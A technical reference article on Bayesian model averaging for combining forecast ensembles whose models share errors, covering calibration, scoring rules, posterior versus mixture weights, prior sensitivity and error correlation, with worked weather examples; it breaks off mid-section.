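# Bayesian Model Averaging for Ensemble Forecasts Whose Models Share Errors

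## Ensembles, weights and two kinds of model error

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for combining the forecasts of several models. Each model supplies a probabilistic forecast, and BMA takes a weighted average of these forecasts. A model's weight is the probability, given past data, that it is the right model. Statisticians developed BMA for situations in which several models fit the same data about equally well, so that picking one would understate how uncertain the analyst should be. Economists, medical researchers and meteorologists now use it.

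Classical Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, which is seldom the case in practical forecasting. Forecasting models use much the same data and make many of the same simplifications, so their errors tend to be correlated. If all the forecasts are too cold, their average is also too cold.

### What an ensemble is

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same quantity. Here y is the outcome, K is the number of forecasts and f_k is the k-th forecast.

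Weather services build the best-known kind of ensemble by running one model many times. An atmospheric model needs starting values for temperature, wind and pressure everywhere, and these can't be measured exactly. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), each ensemble member therefore starts from slightly perturbed initial data and evolves a little differently. Since 1 July 2025, the centre has also run an ensemble of 51 forecasts from a machine-learning model, which vary because of random noise inside the network (ECMWF, 2025). Within each ensemble, the members are interchangeable. There are no grounds for trusting one over another, so there is little point in giving them different weights. They also share a model and therefore its errors.

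A multimodel ensemble combines forecasts from different groups, each with its own model. Its members are distinguishable and have track records, so unequal weights can make sense. In *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting use weights that reflect each member's relative skill over a training period. Some ensembles fall between the two kinds. The University of Washington's ensemble for the Pacific Northwest, which supplies several of the numbers below, had five members in 2000, all runs of a single weather model started with conditions from different forecasting centres.

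Economists more often have a single data set to which they can fit many different equations. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, cites research on whether capital punishment deters murder. Durlauf and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the estimate and got answers ranging from 63.6 lives lost per execution to 20.9 lives saved. An analyst who picked one of those equations and reported its margin of error would leave out most of the uncertainty. If the homicide records are faulty, though, fitting more equations won't correct the error, because every equation relies on the same records.

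### Judging a forecast that comes as probabilities

A point forecast is a single number, such as 20 °C at noon tomorrow. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible value. For example, a bell curve centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees gives about a two-in-three chance of a temperature between 18 and 22 °C. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) lists the people who need predictive distributions. Hospital planners need to know how high the case count might get, and grid operators must balance supply and demand when both are uncertain.

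A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about ninety out of a hundred 90% intervals should contain the outcome. The Washington ensemble was poorly calibrated. It had five members, so if the observation behaved like a sixth, it would be the lowest or highest of the six values a third of the time. The ensemble's range should therefore contain the observed temperature 66.7% of the time. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues found in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (2005) that it did so only 29% of the time.

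Sharpness is how narrow a predictive distribution is, and it depends on the forecasts alone. The Washington ensemble's range was sharp, averaging 2.5 degrees wide, but poorly calibrated. An interval based on the season's past temperatures, the same every day, was calibrated but nearly useless, because it had to be 17.2 degrees wide to contain two-thirds of the observations. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) set the goal of making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

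A scoring rule measures both qualities at once by comparing each predictive distribution with what happened. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation σ it is

−½ ln(2πσ²) − (y − m)² / (2σ²).

With m = 20 and σ = 2, an outcome of 21 °C scores −1.74 and an outcome of 26 °C scores −6.11, where higher is better. With σ = 4, the scores would be −2.34 and −3.43. The narrower forecast scores 0.60 higher at 21 °C but 2.68 lower at 26 °C, which is why this rule penalizes overconfidence so heavily.

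The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is gentler. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, the CRPS is the average distance from X to the outcome minus half the average distance from X to X′. For the same bell curve, the score is 1.79 − 1.13 = 0.66 degrees if the outcome is 21 °C and 4.87 degrees if it is 26 °C. Lower is better, and for a point forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error.

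Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent papers put a minus sign in front of the log score, so that lower is better for both rules. They also warn that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is, so the choice of rule matters.

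A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues illustrates the measures. Each of the 10,000 rounds draws a state of the world μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster issues an equal-weight average of the ideal forecast and a copy shifted one unit left or right at random.

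| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 | 0.56 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 | 0.78 |

Width and the two scores distinguish the three forecasters, but coverage does not. The unfocused forecaster averages a good predictive distribution with a displaced one, which is roughly what a combination of unequal models does. In this example, the result is calibrated but wider than it needs to be.

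### Why averaging helps, and what it leaves behind

Suppose two forecasters predict 17 °C and 22 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 20 °C. Their errors are −3 and +2, but the average of their forecasts is 19.5, which is off by only half a degree. If they had predicted 23 and 22 instead, the average would be 22.5, which is off by 2.5 degrees, while the better forecaster is off by 2. Averaging still protects a user who can't tell in advance which forecaster is better, since the error of the average is never larger than the average size of the individual errors. But averaging helps most when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth.

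Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed about two hundred works and called the results virtually unanimous: combining forecasts improves accuracy, and a simple average often does as well as a more elaborate method. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, reach a similar conclusion after another thirty years of studies. They add that forecasts seldom fall evenly on both sides of the true value, because forecasters usually train their models on overlapping information and use similar methods.

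It helps to split each model's error into two parts:

f_k − y = b + e_k.

The shared error b is the part that all the models have in common on a given occasion. The own error e_k is the part that belongs to model k and that the other models do not share. Now take any weights w_1, …, w_K that add up to one. The error of the weighted average is

b + (w_1 e_1 + … + w_K e_K).

In the bracket, the models' own positive and negative errors offset one another, and they do so more fully as the number of models grows. The shared error b stays the same whatever the weights, because every model has the same b and the weights add up to one.

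The Washington ensemble shows how large b can be. In one forecast for the town of Packwood in June 2000, the five members gave 283.9, 284.5, 290.0, 290.6 and 291.7 kelvins, all colder than the observed 292.6. In 71% of all cases, the members were either all too cold or all too warm. Over the whole test period, the root-mean-square errors of the five members ranged from 3.15 to 3.76 degrees, and their plain average had an error of 3.18, slightly worse than the best member. If the five errors had been unbiased and unrelated, the average would have had an error of about 1.5 degrees.

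Part of b would exist even in a perfect ensemble, whose members are random draws from the true distribution of tomorrow's temperature, because all the members share the gap between the centre of that distribution and the temperature that actually occurs. The rest comes from what the models have in common, such as the same physics or the same gaps in the observations. When Raftery and colleagues corrected each member's forecasts with a straight-line fit to recent observations, the errors fell by only about 5%, so most of the shared part must have varied from case to case and could not be removed by subtracting a fixed offset.

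### Two questions about a weight

A weight is a number between zero and one, which people have wanted to use to express either how likely a model is to be right or how much its forecast should count.

The probability that a model is true can differ greatly from the weight it should get in a combination. Gneiting and colleagues, forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, included a method called persistence, which takes the latest measured wind speed as its forecast. Wind speed does not stay constant, so the probability that persistence is the true model is zero, yet they call it surprisingly skilful, and a sensible combination might well give it some weight. Conversely, a model that is very likely to be right may add almost nothing to a combination that already contains a nearly identical model.

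Clemen traces an argument over how to interpret the weights to around 1980, when Bunn and French disagreed about whether to combine forecasts by the probability that one will outperform another or by the probability that a model represents the true process. The two interpretations are still not fully distinguished. Raftery and colleagues describe their own weights both as probabilities that a given member is the best and as measures of each member's contribution to predictive skill.

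The history explains some of the confusion. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), Bates and Granger combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, with weights based on each set's past errors, and got a lower mean-square error than either set alone. They were asking how much each forecast should count. The other question came from statistics. The economist Edward Leamer described BMA in his 1978 book *Specification Searches*. In *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, he recalls the Michigan economics faculty searching for a workable model and then teaching a theory of inference that took the model as given. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) collected the methods in a tutorial, *Bayesian model averaging*, and warned that ignoring the search makes conclusions overconfident. In 2005 Raftery and colleagues applied the name to weather ensembles, and "BMA weight" has had two different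 meanings since.

Under either reading, a forecaster has K forecasts and needs one predictive distribution that is calibrated and as sharp as calibration allows. Raftery and colleagues corrected each of the five temperature forecasts for bias, put a bell curve around each, and averaged the curves using weights estimated from the previous 25 days. Their 66.7% intervals contained 66.9% of the observations and were 5.3 degrees wide on average, about twice as wide as the raw ensemble's range and less than a third as wide as intervals based on past temperatures. So calibration is possible even when the models share a large error, because the forecaster sets the width of the bell curves from past errors, which include b. But widening a curve doesn't correct its centre, and the curve will be too narrow whenever the models share an error larger than those in the training period.

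## Weights as the probability that a model is true

If each weight is the probability that a model is the right one, the weights follow from the law of total probability and Bayes' theorem once the analyst has supplied a list of models and their prior probabilities. Statisticians call these posterior-probability weights. They differ from the mixture weights that Raftery and colleagues fitted to the Washington temperatures.

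### From Bayes' theorem to a weight

Let D be the past data and M_1, …, M_K the candidate models, and suppose that exactly one of them is true. The law of total probability then splits the forecast of the outcome y into K cases:

p(y | D) = w_1 p(y | M_1, D) + … + w_K p(y | M_K, D).

Here p(y | M_k, D) is the predictive distribution of model k fitted to the data D, and w_k = p(M_k | D) is the probability that model k is true given those data. Steel presents this as an extension of ordinary Bayesian practice, which already averages over the unknown parameters inside a model. BMA treats the identity of the model as another unknown and averages over that too.

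Bayes' theorem supplies the weight:

w_k = p(D | M_k) p(M_k) / [p(D | M_1) p(M_1) + … + p(D | M_K) p(M_K)].

The prior probability p(M_k) expresses how plausible the model was before the data came in. The other factor, p(D | M_k), is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the observed data. Most models have unknown parameters θ_k, so this probability is an average over their prior distribution:

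p(D | M_k) = ∫ p(D | θ_k, M_k) p(θ_k | M_k) dθ_k.

As Raftery (1995) stresses in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, the formula averages over the parameters instead of picking the best-fitting ones. A flexible model can fit almost any data at some value of θ_k, but the average also includes the values that fit badly, so unneeded flexibility lowers the marginal likelihood.

For two models the denominators cancel, which leaves

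posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds,

where the Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods. In *Bayes Factors* (1995), Kass and Raftery define the evidence in the data as exactly this multiplier, because it is the same whatever odds the analyst started with.

The marginal likelihood also measures how well a model forecasts. The probability of a series of observations is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, so the log marginal likelihood is the total log score the model would get by forecasting each observation from the ones before it. Raftery therefore interprets the model favored by the Bayes factor as the one likely to forecast new data better, which doesn't require any model to be true.

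An analyst with no preference usually gives each of the K models the prior probability 1/K. In a review of 587 articles on BMA, Fragoso and Louzada Neto remark that many authors are reluctant to state their prior over models. Equal probabilities can still favor models of certain sizes. Raftery's crime data for 47 US states have 15 candidate predictors, which makes 2^15 = 32,768 possible regression models. Giving each model the same probability puts 88% of the total on models with five to ten predictors, because most of the possible models are that size.

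The integral is the hard part of the calculation, and it seldom has an exact solution. One way around it is to draw parameter values at random and average the likelihoods. A cruder approximation is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). With many observations the likelihood forms a narrow peak around the best-fitting parameters, so the integral is roughly the height of the peak times its volume times the prior density there. The peak's width in each direction shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. With d_k parameters its volume shrinks like n^(−d_k/2). Taking logarithms and dropping the terms that do not grow with n gives

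ln p(D | M_k) ≈ ln L_k − (d_k / 2) ln n,

where L_k is the maximum likelihood. BIC is minus twice the right-hand side, and the weights are proportional to p(M_k) exp(−BIC_k / 2). Kass and Raftery recommend it as a rough approximation that does not require the analyst to evaluate a prior. The prior has not gone away, though. Raftery notes that BIC corresponds closely to one particular choice of prior, which he considers reasonable for many purposes.

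### A worked example with two models

Suppose a town's noon temperature averaged 1.0 °C above a weather service's forecast over 16 days, and the daily gap between them has a known standard deviation of 2 °C. N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Model M_1 has no bias, so each day's gap follows N(0, 4). Model M_2 has a constant unknown bias θ with prior N(0, 1), so each day's gap follows N(θ, 4) given θ. Each model has prior probability one half.

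The average of 16 gaps has a standard error of 2/√16 = 0.5 °C. Under M_1 the average follows N(0, 0.25), so the density at the observed value of 1.0 is 0.108. Under M_2 the uncertainty about θ adds to the variance, so the average follows N(0, 1.25) and the density is 0.239. The scatter of the gaps around their average is equally probable under both models, so it cancels in the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is 0.239 / 0.108 = 2.2 in favour of M_2, which gives weights of 0.69 for M_2 and 0.31 for M_1.

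A shortcut that Fragoso and Louzada Neto credit to Chib gives the same number. At any parameter value, the marginal likelihood equals the likelihood times the prior density, divided by the posterior density. At θ = 0 the two models have the same likelihood, so the Bayes factor is M_2's prior density at zero divided by its posterior density there, 0.399 / 0.180 = 2.2.

The service forecasts 20 °C for tomorrow. Under M_1 the temperature follows N(20, 4). Under M_2 the estimated bias is 0.8 °C, a little below the observed average because the prior pulls it towards zero, and the temperature follows N(20.8, 4.2). The combined forecast has mean 0.31 × 20 + 0.69 × 20.8 = 20.55 °C. Its variance is the weighted average of the two variances, 4.14, plus 0.14 because the two means differ, so its standard deviation is 2.07 °C. The probability that the temperature exceeds 23 °C is 6.7% under M_1 and 14.2%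 under M_2, and the weighted average is 11.8%.

BIC comes close, giving M_2 a weight of 65% instead of 69%. The best-fitting bias raises the likelihood by a factor of e² = 7.4, and the penalty for the extra parameter divides that factor by √16 = 4, so the approximate Bayes factor is 1.85.

### The assumption that one model is true

The sum over models in the first line of the derivation holds only if the models are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. If two models could both be true, the sum would count the overlap twice. M_1 and M_2 are mutually exclusive, even though M_1 looks like the special case θ = 0 of M_2, because a continuous prior on θ gives the exact value zero no probability. In practice, lists of models often violate mutual exclusivity because they contain near-copies of the same model, so one version of BMA drops the requirement.

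Coverage is the harder condition to meet. If the analyst adds a case M_0, "something else", with its own prior probability, Bayes' theorem requires p(D | M_0), and nobody can compute the probability of the data under an unstated model. Classical BMA avoids the problem by setting p(M_0) to zero. The 2.2 to 1 odds between M_1 and M_2 do not depend on this step, because they involve only those two models. The 69% figure does depend on it, so Raftery's definition adds in brackets that the probability of M_1 being correct is "given that either M1 or M2 is".

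*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) defines three situations an analyst can be in, which Bernardo and Smith named. A problem is M-closed if the true model is on the list of candidate models, though the analyst does not know which one it is. It is M-complete if the analyst can state a model believed to be true but leaves it off the list, perhaps because simpler models are easier to compute or explain. It is M-open if the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down. Weather and the economy are M-open for practical purposes.

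In the M-closed case, no other method beats BMA on average. Yao (2019) gives two arguments for this in *Bayesian Aggregation*. First, if a decision maker gets one point for naming the true model and nothing otherwise, the expected number of points for naming model k is exactly w_k. Second, if the analyst's beliefs are right, the BMA weights maximise the expected log score of the combined forecast, because the log score is proper. For those beliefs to be right, the list of models must be right and the priors for the parameters must match the population from which the true values come.

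Pedro Domingos compared BMA with other ways of combining classifiers on benchmark data, found that BMA performed worst, and suggested that it might be flawed. Minka (2002) replied in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that BMA is "soft model selection". The weights represent uncertainty about which single model produced all the data, and that uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.

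Minka's illustration has three overlapping circles on a plane. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle alone is one hypothesis about the class. An equal vote among the three circles classifies every point correctly. As the training set grows, BMA moves away from the equal vote toward the circle that fits slightly better than the others, and BMA's accuracy falls. Even if two models had error rates of 20% and 19.99%, BMA would eventually put all its weight on the better one. An analyst can still use Bayes' theorem to reach the equal vote if the hypotheses are combinations of the circles. The analyst then infers which combination produced the data, an approach similar to stacking, which chooses weights by predictive score.

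### When every model on the list is wrong

In M-open and M-complete problems, the weight of BMA ends up on the model that is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the truth has density g and the model has density f, the divergence is

KL(g, f) = ∫ g(x) ln[g(x) / f(x)] dx.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of f from g is the average log score that a forecaster loses by issuing f when the outcomes come from g. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by m, it is m²/2.

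Each new observation changes the log odds between two models by the difference in their log scores, which on average equals the difference between their divergences from the truth. Suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and the candidates are N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.6, 1), with equal prior weights. Their divergences are 0.125 and 0.18, so the log odds in favour of the nearer model grow by 0.055 per observation on average. After 100 observations the expected log odds are 5.5, which corresponds to a weight of 99.6%. However, the average of the two means is 0.05, close to the true mean of 0, and an equal average of the two densities has a divergence of about 0.018, one seventh of the nearer model's. The BMA weights stay close to equal only while data are scarce, and nearly all the weight moves to the nearer model as data accumulate.

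The expected log odds hide how widely the actual ones scatter. An observation x adds 0.055 − 1.1x to the log odds, and x has a standard deviation of 1, so after 100 observations the log odds have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 11. The farther model often wins, and wins by a large margin:

| Observations | Expected log odds for the nearer model | Weight at that value | Data sets in which the farther model gets more than 99% |
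|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 63% | 7% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 99.6% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 55 | almost 100% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 550 | almost 100% | almost none |

Yang and Zhu (2018), writing about evolutionary trees in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, say this method becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable. The first Bayesian analysis of an evolutionary tree, for five great apes, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions. Biologists now often print probabilities on a tree only where they fall below 100%.

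Their simplest case is a fair coin with two equally wrong models, one with a 40% chance of heads and one with 60%. The odds in favor of the 40% model are 1.5 raised to the number of tails minus the number of heads, so 490 heads in 1,000 tosses give odds of about 3,300 to 1 for that model, and 510 heads give the same odds for the other. Both results are ordinary for a fair coin. With 1,000 tosses, only 27% of data sets leave the weights between 1% and 99%, and with a million tosses fewer than 1% do. Changing 40% to 42% makes that model less wrong, but the 60% model still gets more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of data sets of 1,000 tosses.

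Yang and Zhu show that this can also happen when the models have free parameters. If the models are equally wrong and still make different predictions at their best-fitting parameter values, the weight goes to 0 or 1 at random as data accumulate. If they make the same predictions at those values, it does not.

For the worse model to receive such strong support, the models' errors must also fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the candidates are instead N(0.5, 1) and N(0.6, 1), the expected log odds after 100 observations are again 5.5, but the standard deviation is now only 1, so the nearer model nearly always receives more weight. This is of little use to the forecaster, because any weighted average of the two means is still at least 0.5 too high. When models share an error, BMA can therefore favor one model strongly and consistently even though all the forecasts miss in the same direction.

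Real applications show the same instability. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a comparison of nine versions of the Smets–Wouters model, a standard model of the economy at central banks. On the original data, one version had a probability of 0.99. They built 1,000 data sets by resampling blocks of the original series and computed the weights on each. In 35% of these data sets, one model had a weight above 99%, but which model it was varied among five. In a study of how brain regions process speech, the published probability that the signal enters through one region was 1.00, but with some resampled data sets the evidence was conclusive for another region.

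For linear regressions Oelrich and colleagues derive where the scatter comes from. If both models assume a noise variance σ² and the true one is σ*², the variance of the log Bayes factor over repeated data sets is

(σ*²/σ²) × ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² / σ² + ½ (σ*²/σ²)² × ‖H_1 − H_2‖².

In the first term, μ_1 and μ_2 are the closest each model can get to the true means of the n observations. For the two normal candidates above, this term is 100 × 1.1² = 121, which gives the standard deviation of 11. The factor ‖H_1 − H_2‖² measures the flexibility that the models do not share. So the weights scatter most when a few models lie far apart, are flexible in different ways, and understate the noise. Oelrich and colleagues therefore prefer one larger model, in which a continuous parameter connects the candidates as special cases, to a short list of separate models.

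With enough data, the weights usually settle on one model, but the exceptions can be severe. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a result by Grünwald and Langford for classification with infinitely many candidate distributions. However much data arrive, the posterior keeps most of its mass on a bad candidate, though which one keeps changing.

A general remedy for overconfidence is to reduce the influence of each observation by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' theorem. Jewson (2026) reviews such methods in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. With η = 0.1, the expected log odds fall from 5.5 to 0.55 and the weight of the nearer model falls from 99.6% to 63%. Any fixed η above zero only delays the concentration of weight on one model, because the log odds still grow with the number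 of observations. Jewson also stresses that more data generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood, though it does reduce the influence of the prior on a model's parameters.

The problem also arises in Large Language Bayes, which uses a language model to write candidate statistical models and weights them by marginal likelihood. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect any of these candidates to be true, so the weight can concentrate on a single wrong one, and proposes stacking instead.

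### Vague priors lower a model's weight

Analysts often choose a very wide prior for a parameter so as not to influence its estimate. In BMA that choice is costly. Take the biased weather service again and widen the prior for the bias in M_2:

| Prior standard deviation of the bias | Estimated bias | Weight of M_2 | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.80 °C | 69% | 20.55 °C |
| 10 °C | 1.00 °C | 27% | 20.27 °C |
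| 100 °C | 1.00 °C | 3.6% | 20.04 °C |

The estimate of the bias is the same in the last two rows, but the odds for M_2 fall tenfold. On the first day, before any data, M_2 forecasts the gap with a standard deviation of about 10 °C in one row and 100 °C in the other, and the wider forecast scores 2.28 lower. A factor of ten corresponds to 2.30, so almost all of the fall comes from the first day, and later forecasts do not reverse it. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues give the same rule for a parameter whose estimate lies between −1 and 1. Raising the prior scale from 10 to 100 divides the model's probability by roughly ten, and raising it to 1,000 divides it by a hundred.

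Steel warns that the weights' sensitivity to the prior does not vanish as the sample grows. In ordinary estimation, by contrast, the prior matters less and less. Additional data can outweigh the factor of ten, but they do not remove it.

Astronomers searching for planets around other stars have encountered this problem. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025) describes a case in which the Bayes factor dropped to 9.89 because a prior on one extra parameter penalised the larger model, although the fitted parameters stayed largely the same. It also quotes a warning from the documentation of a widely used program that the evidence depends entirely on the "size" of the prior.

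The basic remedy is to repeat the calculation under a range of reasonable priors and report how much the weights change. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that this can require a prohibitive amount of computation for complex models. Another approach reduces the prior's influence. Intrinsic BMA uses a small part of the data to turn a vague prior into a definite one, computes the marginal likelihood on the rest, and averages over different ways of splitting the data. Fractional Bayes factors serve the same purpose without averaging over splits. If M_2's prior were first updated on even a few days of real forecasts, widening the original prior from 10 to 100 °C would hardly affect the weights.

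### Errors that persist over time

The other common fault is to compute the likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of successive observations as if the model's errors were independent. A model that is too warm today is often too warm tomorrow, so its errors are correlated over time.

Suppose the 100 observations in the example with truth N(0, 1) formed a sequence with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. They would then give only as much information about the mean as about 6.2 independent observations. Computed correctly, the expected log odds would be 0.34 and the weight of the nearer model 58%. If an analyst ignored the correlation, the expected log odds would still be 5.5, but the values would vary between data sets with a standard deviation of about 46. Nearly every data set would give one model a weight near 100%, and the two models would be almost equally likely to receive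 it.

Groundwater modellers also found weights near 100%. A 2013 study, *Effects of error covariance structure on estimation of model averaging weights*, traced them to a likelihood that included only measurement errors, which are small and uncorrelated over time. The model's own errors are larger and persist over time. The remedy is to use the covariance matrix of the total errors, which has an entry for every pair of observation times.

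Nobody knows that matrix in advance, so the method estimates it iteratively. The analyst first calibrates the model as if the errors were independent and examines the residuals. If the residuals are correlated, the analyst fits a time-series model to them, builds the full matrix from it and calibrates again, repeating these steps until the parameters stop changing.

Lu, Ye and colleagues tested the idea on four models of how uranium moves through groundwater in *Effects of Temporal Error Correlation on Quantification of Predictive Uncertainty* (2013). They generated 120 observations from a known true model, calibrated the four models on them, and predicted a further experiment. Using measurement error alone gave one model a weight of 100%, and the 95% intervals of the combined forecast contained only 25% of the true values. Using the total errors gave two models weights of 72.4% and 27.6%,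 and the intervals contained all the true values. Coverage of 100% is somewhat too high for a 95% interval, but much closer to the target than 25%. They also report better predictions on real column experiments.

The matrix describes one model's errors at different times. It makes the weights less extreme, but it does not show whether two models share errors.

### When the assumption does little harm

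Classical BMA suits problems where one of the candidate models is true, as in a computer simulation or a choice between two explanations that cover all the possibilities. Even then, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a post on a statistics blog, points out that choosing models by how well they forecast held-out data can do better in small samples.

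In M-open problems, the damage depends on how far the weights have moved. With few observations, or with models that the data barely distinguish, the weights stay moderate and BMA behaves like an ordinary average. In the weather-service example, a split of 69% to 31% gives a sensible compromise whether or not either model is true. Averaging models that make nearly the same predictions is also safe, because any weights give nearly the same forecast. And if one model is much better than the rest and no mixture improves on it, the forecaster wants the weight to concentrate on that model. Even then, according to the same blog post, the closest model on the list can still be arbitrarily far from the truth.

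*On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress* (2025) cites a comparison by Kaplan in which BMA also predicted slightly better than stacking on real data, from PISA 2018, the international survey of 15-year-olds' school skills. BMA did better although stacking is designed for the M-open case, where none of the candidate models is true, and no regression model of test scores is literally true.

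## Fitting weights to an ensemble's past forecasts

A weather model produces one temperature for each place and time, without probabilities, so it has no marginal likelihood and Bayes' theorem cannot give it a weight. Raftery and colleagues supplied the probabilities by putting bell curves around the Washington forecasts. The weights are mixture weights, chosen to maximise the likelihood of a weighted sum of the forecast densities. As data accumulate, these weights behave quite differently from the posterior probabilities of classical BMA.

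### The procedure

The training data are past cases, each consisting of the K forecasts for one place and time and the outcome y that followed. The first step is a bias correction. For each member separately, a straight-line regression of the outcomes on the forecasts gives a corrected forecast

m_k = α_k + β_k f_k.

The intercept α_k removes a constant error, and a slope β_k below one pulls unusual forecasts back towards the average.

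The second step places a normal density on each corrected forecast, with the same standard deviation σ for every member. The predictive distribution is then

p(y | f_1, …, f_K) = w_1 N(y; m_1, σ²) + … + w_K N(y; m_K, σ²),

where N(y; m, σ²) is the normal density at y and the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

The third step chooses the weights and σ that make the training outcomes most probable. The log-likelihood contains the logarithm of a sum, so no formula gives these values directly. Raftery and colleagues use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which supposes that one member was the "best" in each past case. If the forecaster knew which one, the estimates could be calculated directly. The weight w_k would be the share of cases in which member k was best, and σ² would be the average squared error of the best members. Since the best members are unknown, the algorithm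 starts from a guess at the weights and σ and alternates between two steps.

The E step computes, for each case t, the probability that member k was the best. This probability is often called the member's responsibility for the case:

z_kt = w_k N(y_t; m_kt, σ²) / [w_1 N(y_t; m_1t, σ²) + … + w_K N(y_t; m_Kt, σ²)].

The M step uses these probabilities to update the weights and the spread over the n training cases:

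w_k = (1/n) Σ_t z_kt,

σ² = (1/n) Σ_t Σ_k z_kt (y_t − m_kt)².

Suppose two members have corrected forecasts of 10 and 14 °C, the current σ is 2 °C, the weights are equal and the observed temperature is 11 °C. The first member missed by 1 degree, so its density is proportional to exp(−1/8) = 0.88. The second missed by 3 degrees, which gives exp(−9/8) = 0.32. The responsibilities are 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.32) = 0.73 and 0.27. Two more cases give enough for an M step:

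| Corrected forecasts (°C) | Observation (°C) | Responsibilities | Squared error, weighted by responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 14 | 11 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 3.15 |
| 15 and 12 | 12 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 2.21 |
| 8 and 9 | 10 | 0.41 and 0.59 | 2.22 |

Averaging the columns gives new weights of 0.46 and 0.54 and a new σ² of 2.53, so σ falls from 2 to 1.59 °C. The next E step uses these values, and the rounds continue until the values stop changing. The likelihood rises in every round, but the algorithm can settle on a local maximum, so the result can depend on the starting values. After the last round, Raftery and colleagues adjust σ once more to minimise the CRPS on the training data.

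The likelihood treats errors at different places and times as independent, although they are not. Raftery and colleagues expect this to do little harm, because the method forecasts one quantity at a time and does not need the joint distribution of several. But the assumption overstates how much information the training data contain about the weights, which matters when there are few data.

### Why these weights are not model probabilities

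Write g_kt for the density that member k gave to the outcome of case t. Classical BMA with equal prior probabilities uses the likelihood

(1/K) [Π_t g_1t + … + Π_t g_Kt],

in which one model produced all the data. The fitted mixture uses

Π_t [w_1 g_1t + … + w_K g_Kt],

in which a different member can be the best in each case. Raftery and colleagues describe w_k as the posterior probability that forecast k is the best one. It would be more exact to say that z_kt is a posterior probability, for one case, and that w_k estimates how often member k is the best. More data make an estimated frequency more precise without pushing it towards 0 or 1.

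In the earlier example, the truth is N(0, 1) and the candidates are N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.6, 1). Classical BMA eventually gives nearly all the weight to the nearer candidate. The mixture weights, with the spread held at 1, settle at about 56% and 44%, because a mixture of the two fits the data better than either alone.

A mixture can still put all its weight on one member. If the candidates are N(0.5, 1) and N(0.6, 1), both too high, the best mixture uses only the first. Mixing helps only when the members' errors fall on opposite sides of the outcome often enough. The regression step removes a constant shared bias like this one before the algorithm fits the weights, but it leaves the part of the shared error that changes from case to case.

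### Where the spread comes from

Let m̄ be the weighted average of the corrected forecasts. The variance of the predictive distribution is

w_1 (m_1 − m̄)² + … + w_K (m_K − m̄)² + σ².

The first part is the between-forecast variance, which measures how much the members disagree in a given case. The second part, σ², is the within-forecast variance, the uncertainty that would remain if the forecaster knew which member was best. With corrected forecasts of 10 and 14 °C, equal weights and σ = 2 °C, each part is 4 °C² and the standard deviation is √8 ≈ 2.83 °C. At Packwood in June 2000, the corrected forecasts fell into two groups about 6 degrees apart. The between-forecast part alone had a standard deviation of 2.9 degrees, and the predictive distribution had two peaks.

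The range of the raw ensemble reflects only the first part. Raftery and colleagues use this to explain why, in many ensembles, errors tend to be larger when members disagree more, yet the ensemble as a whole is too narrow. The correlation between daily spread and daily error in the Washington ensemble was 0.18 for temperature and 0.42 for sea-level pressure.

The within-forecast part also absorbs shared error. In the notation of this reference, the error of a plain average of K members has variance t² + s²/K, while the members' disagreement has an average variance of only s²(1 − 1/K), because b cancels when one forecast is subtracted from another. For the stated variance to match the actual one, σ² has to supply the difference:

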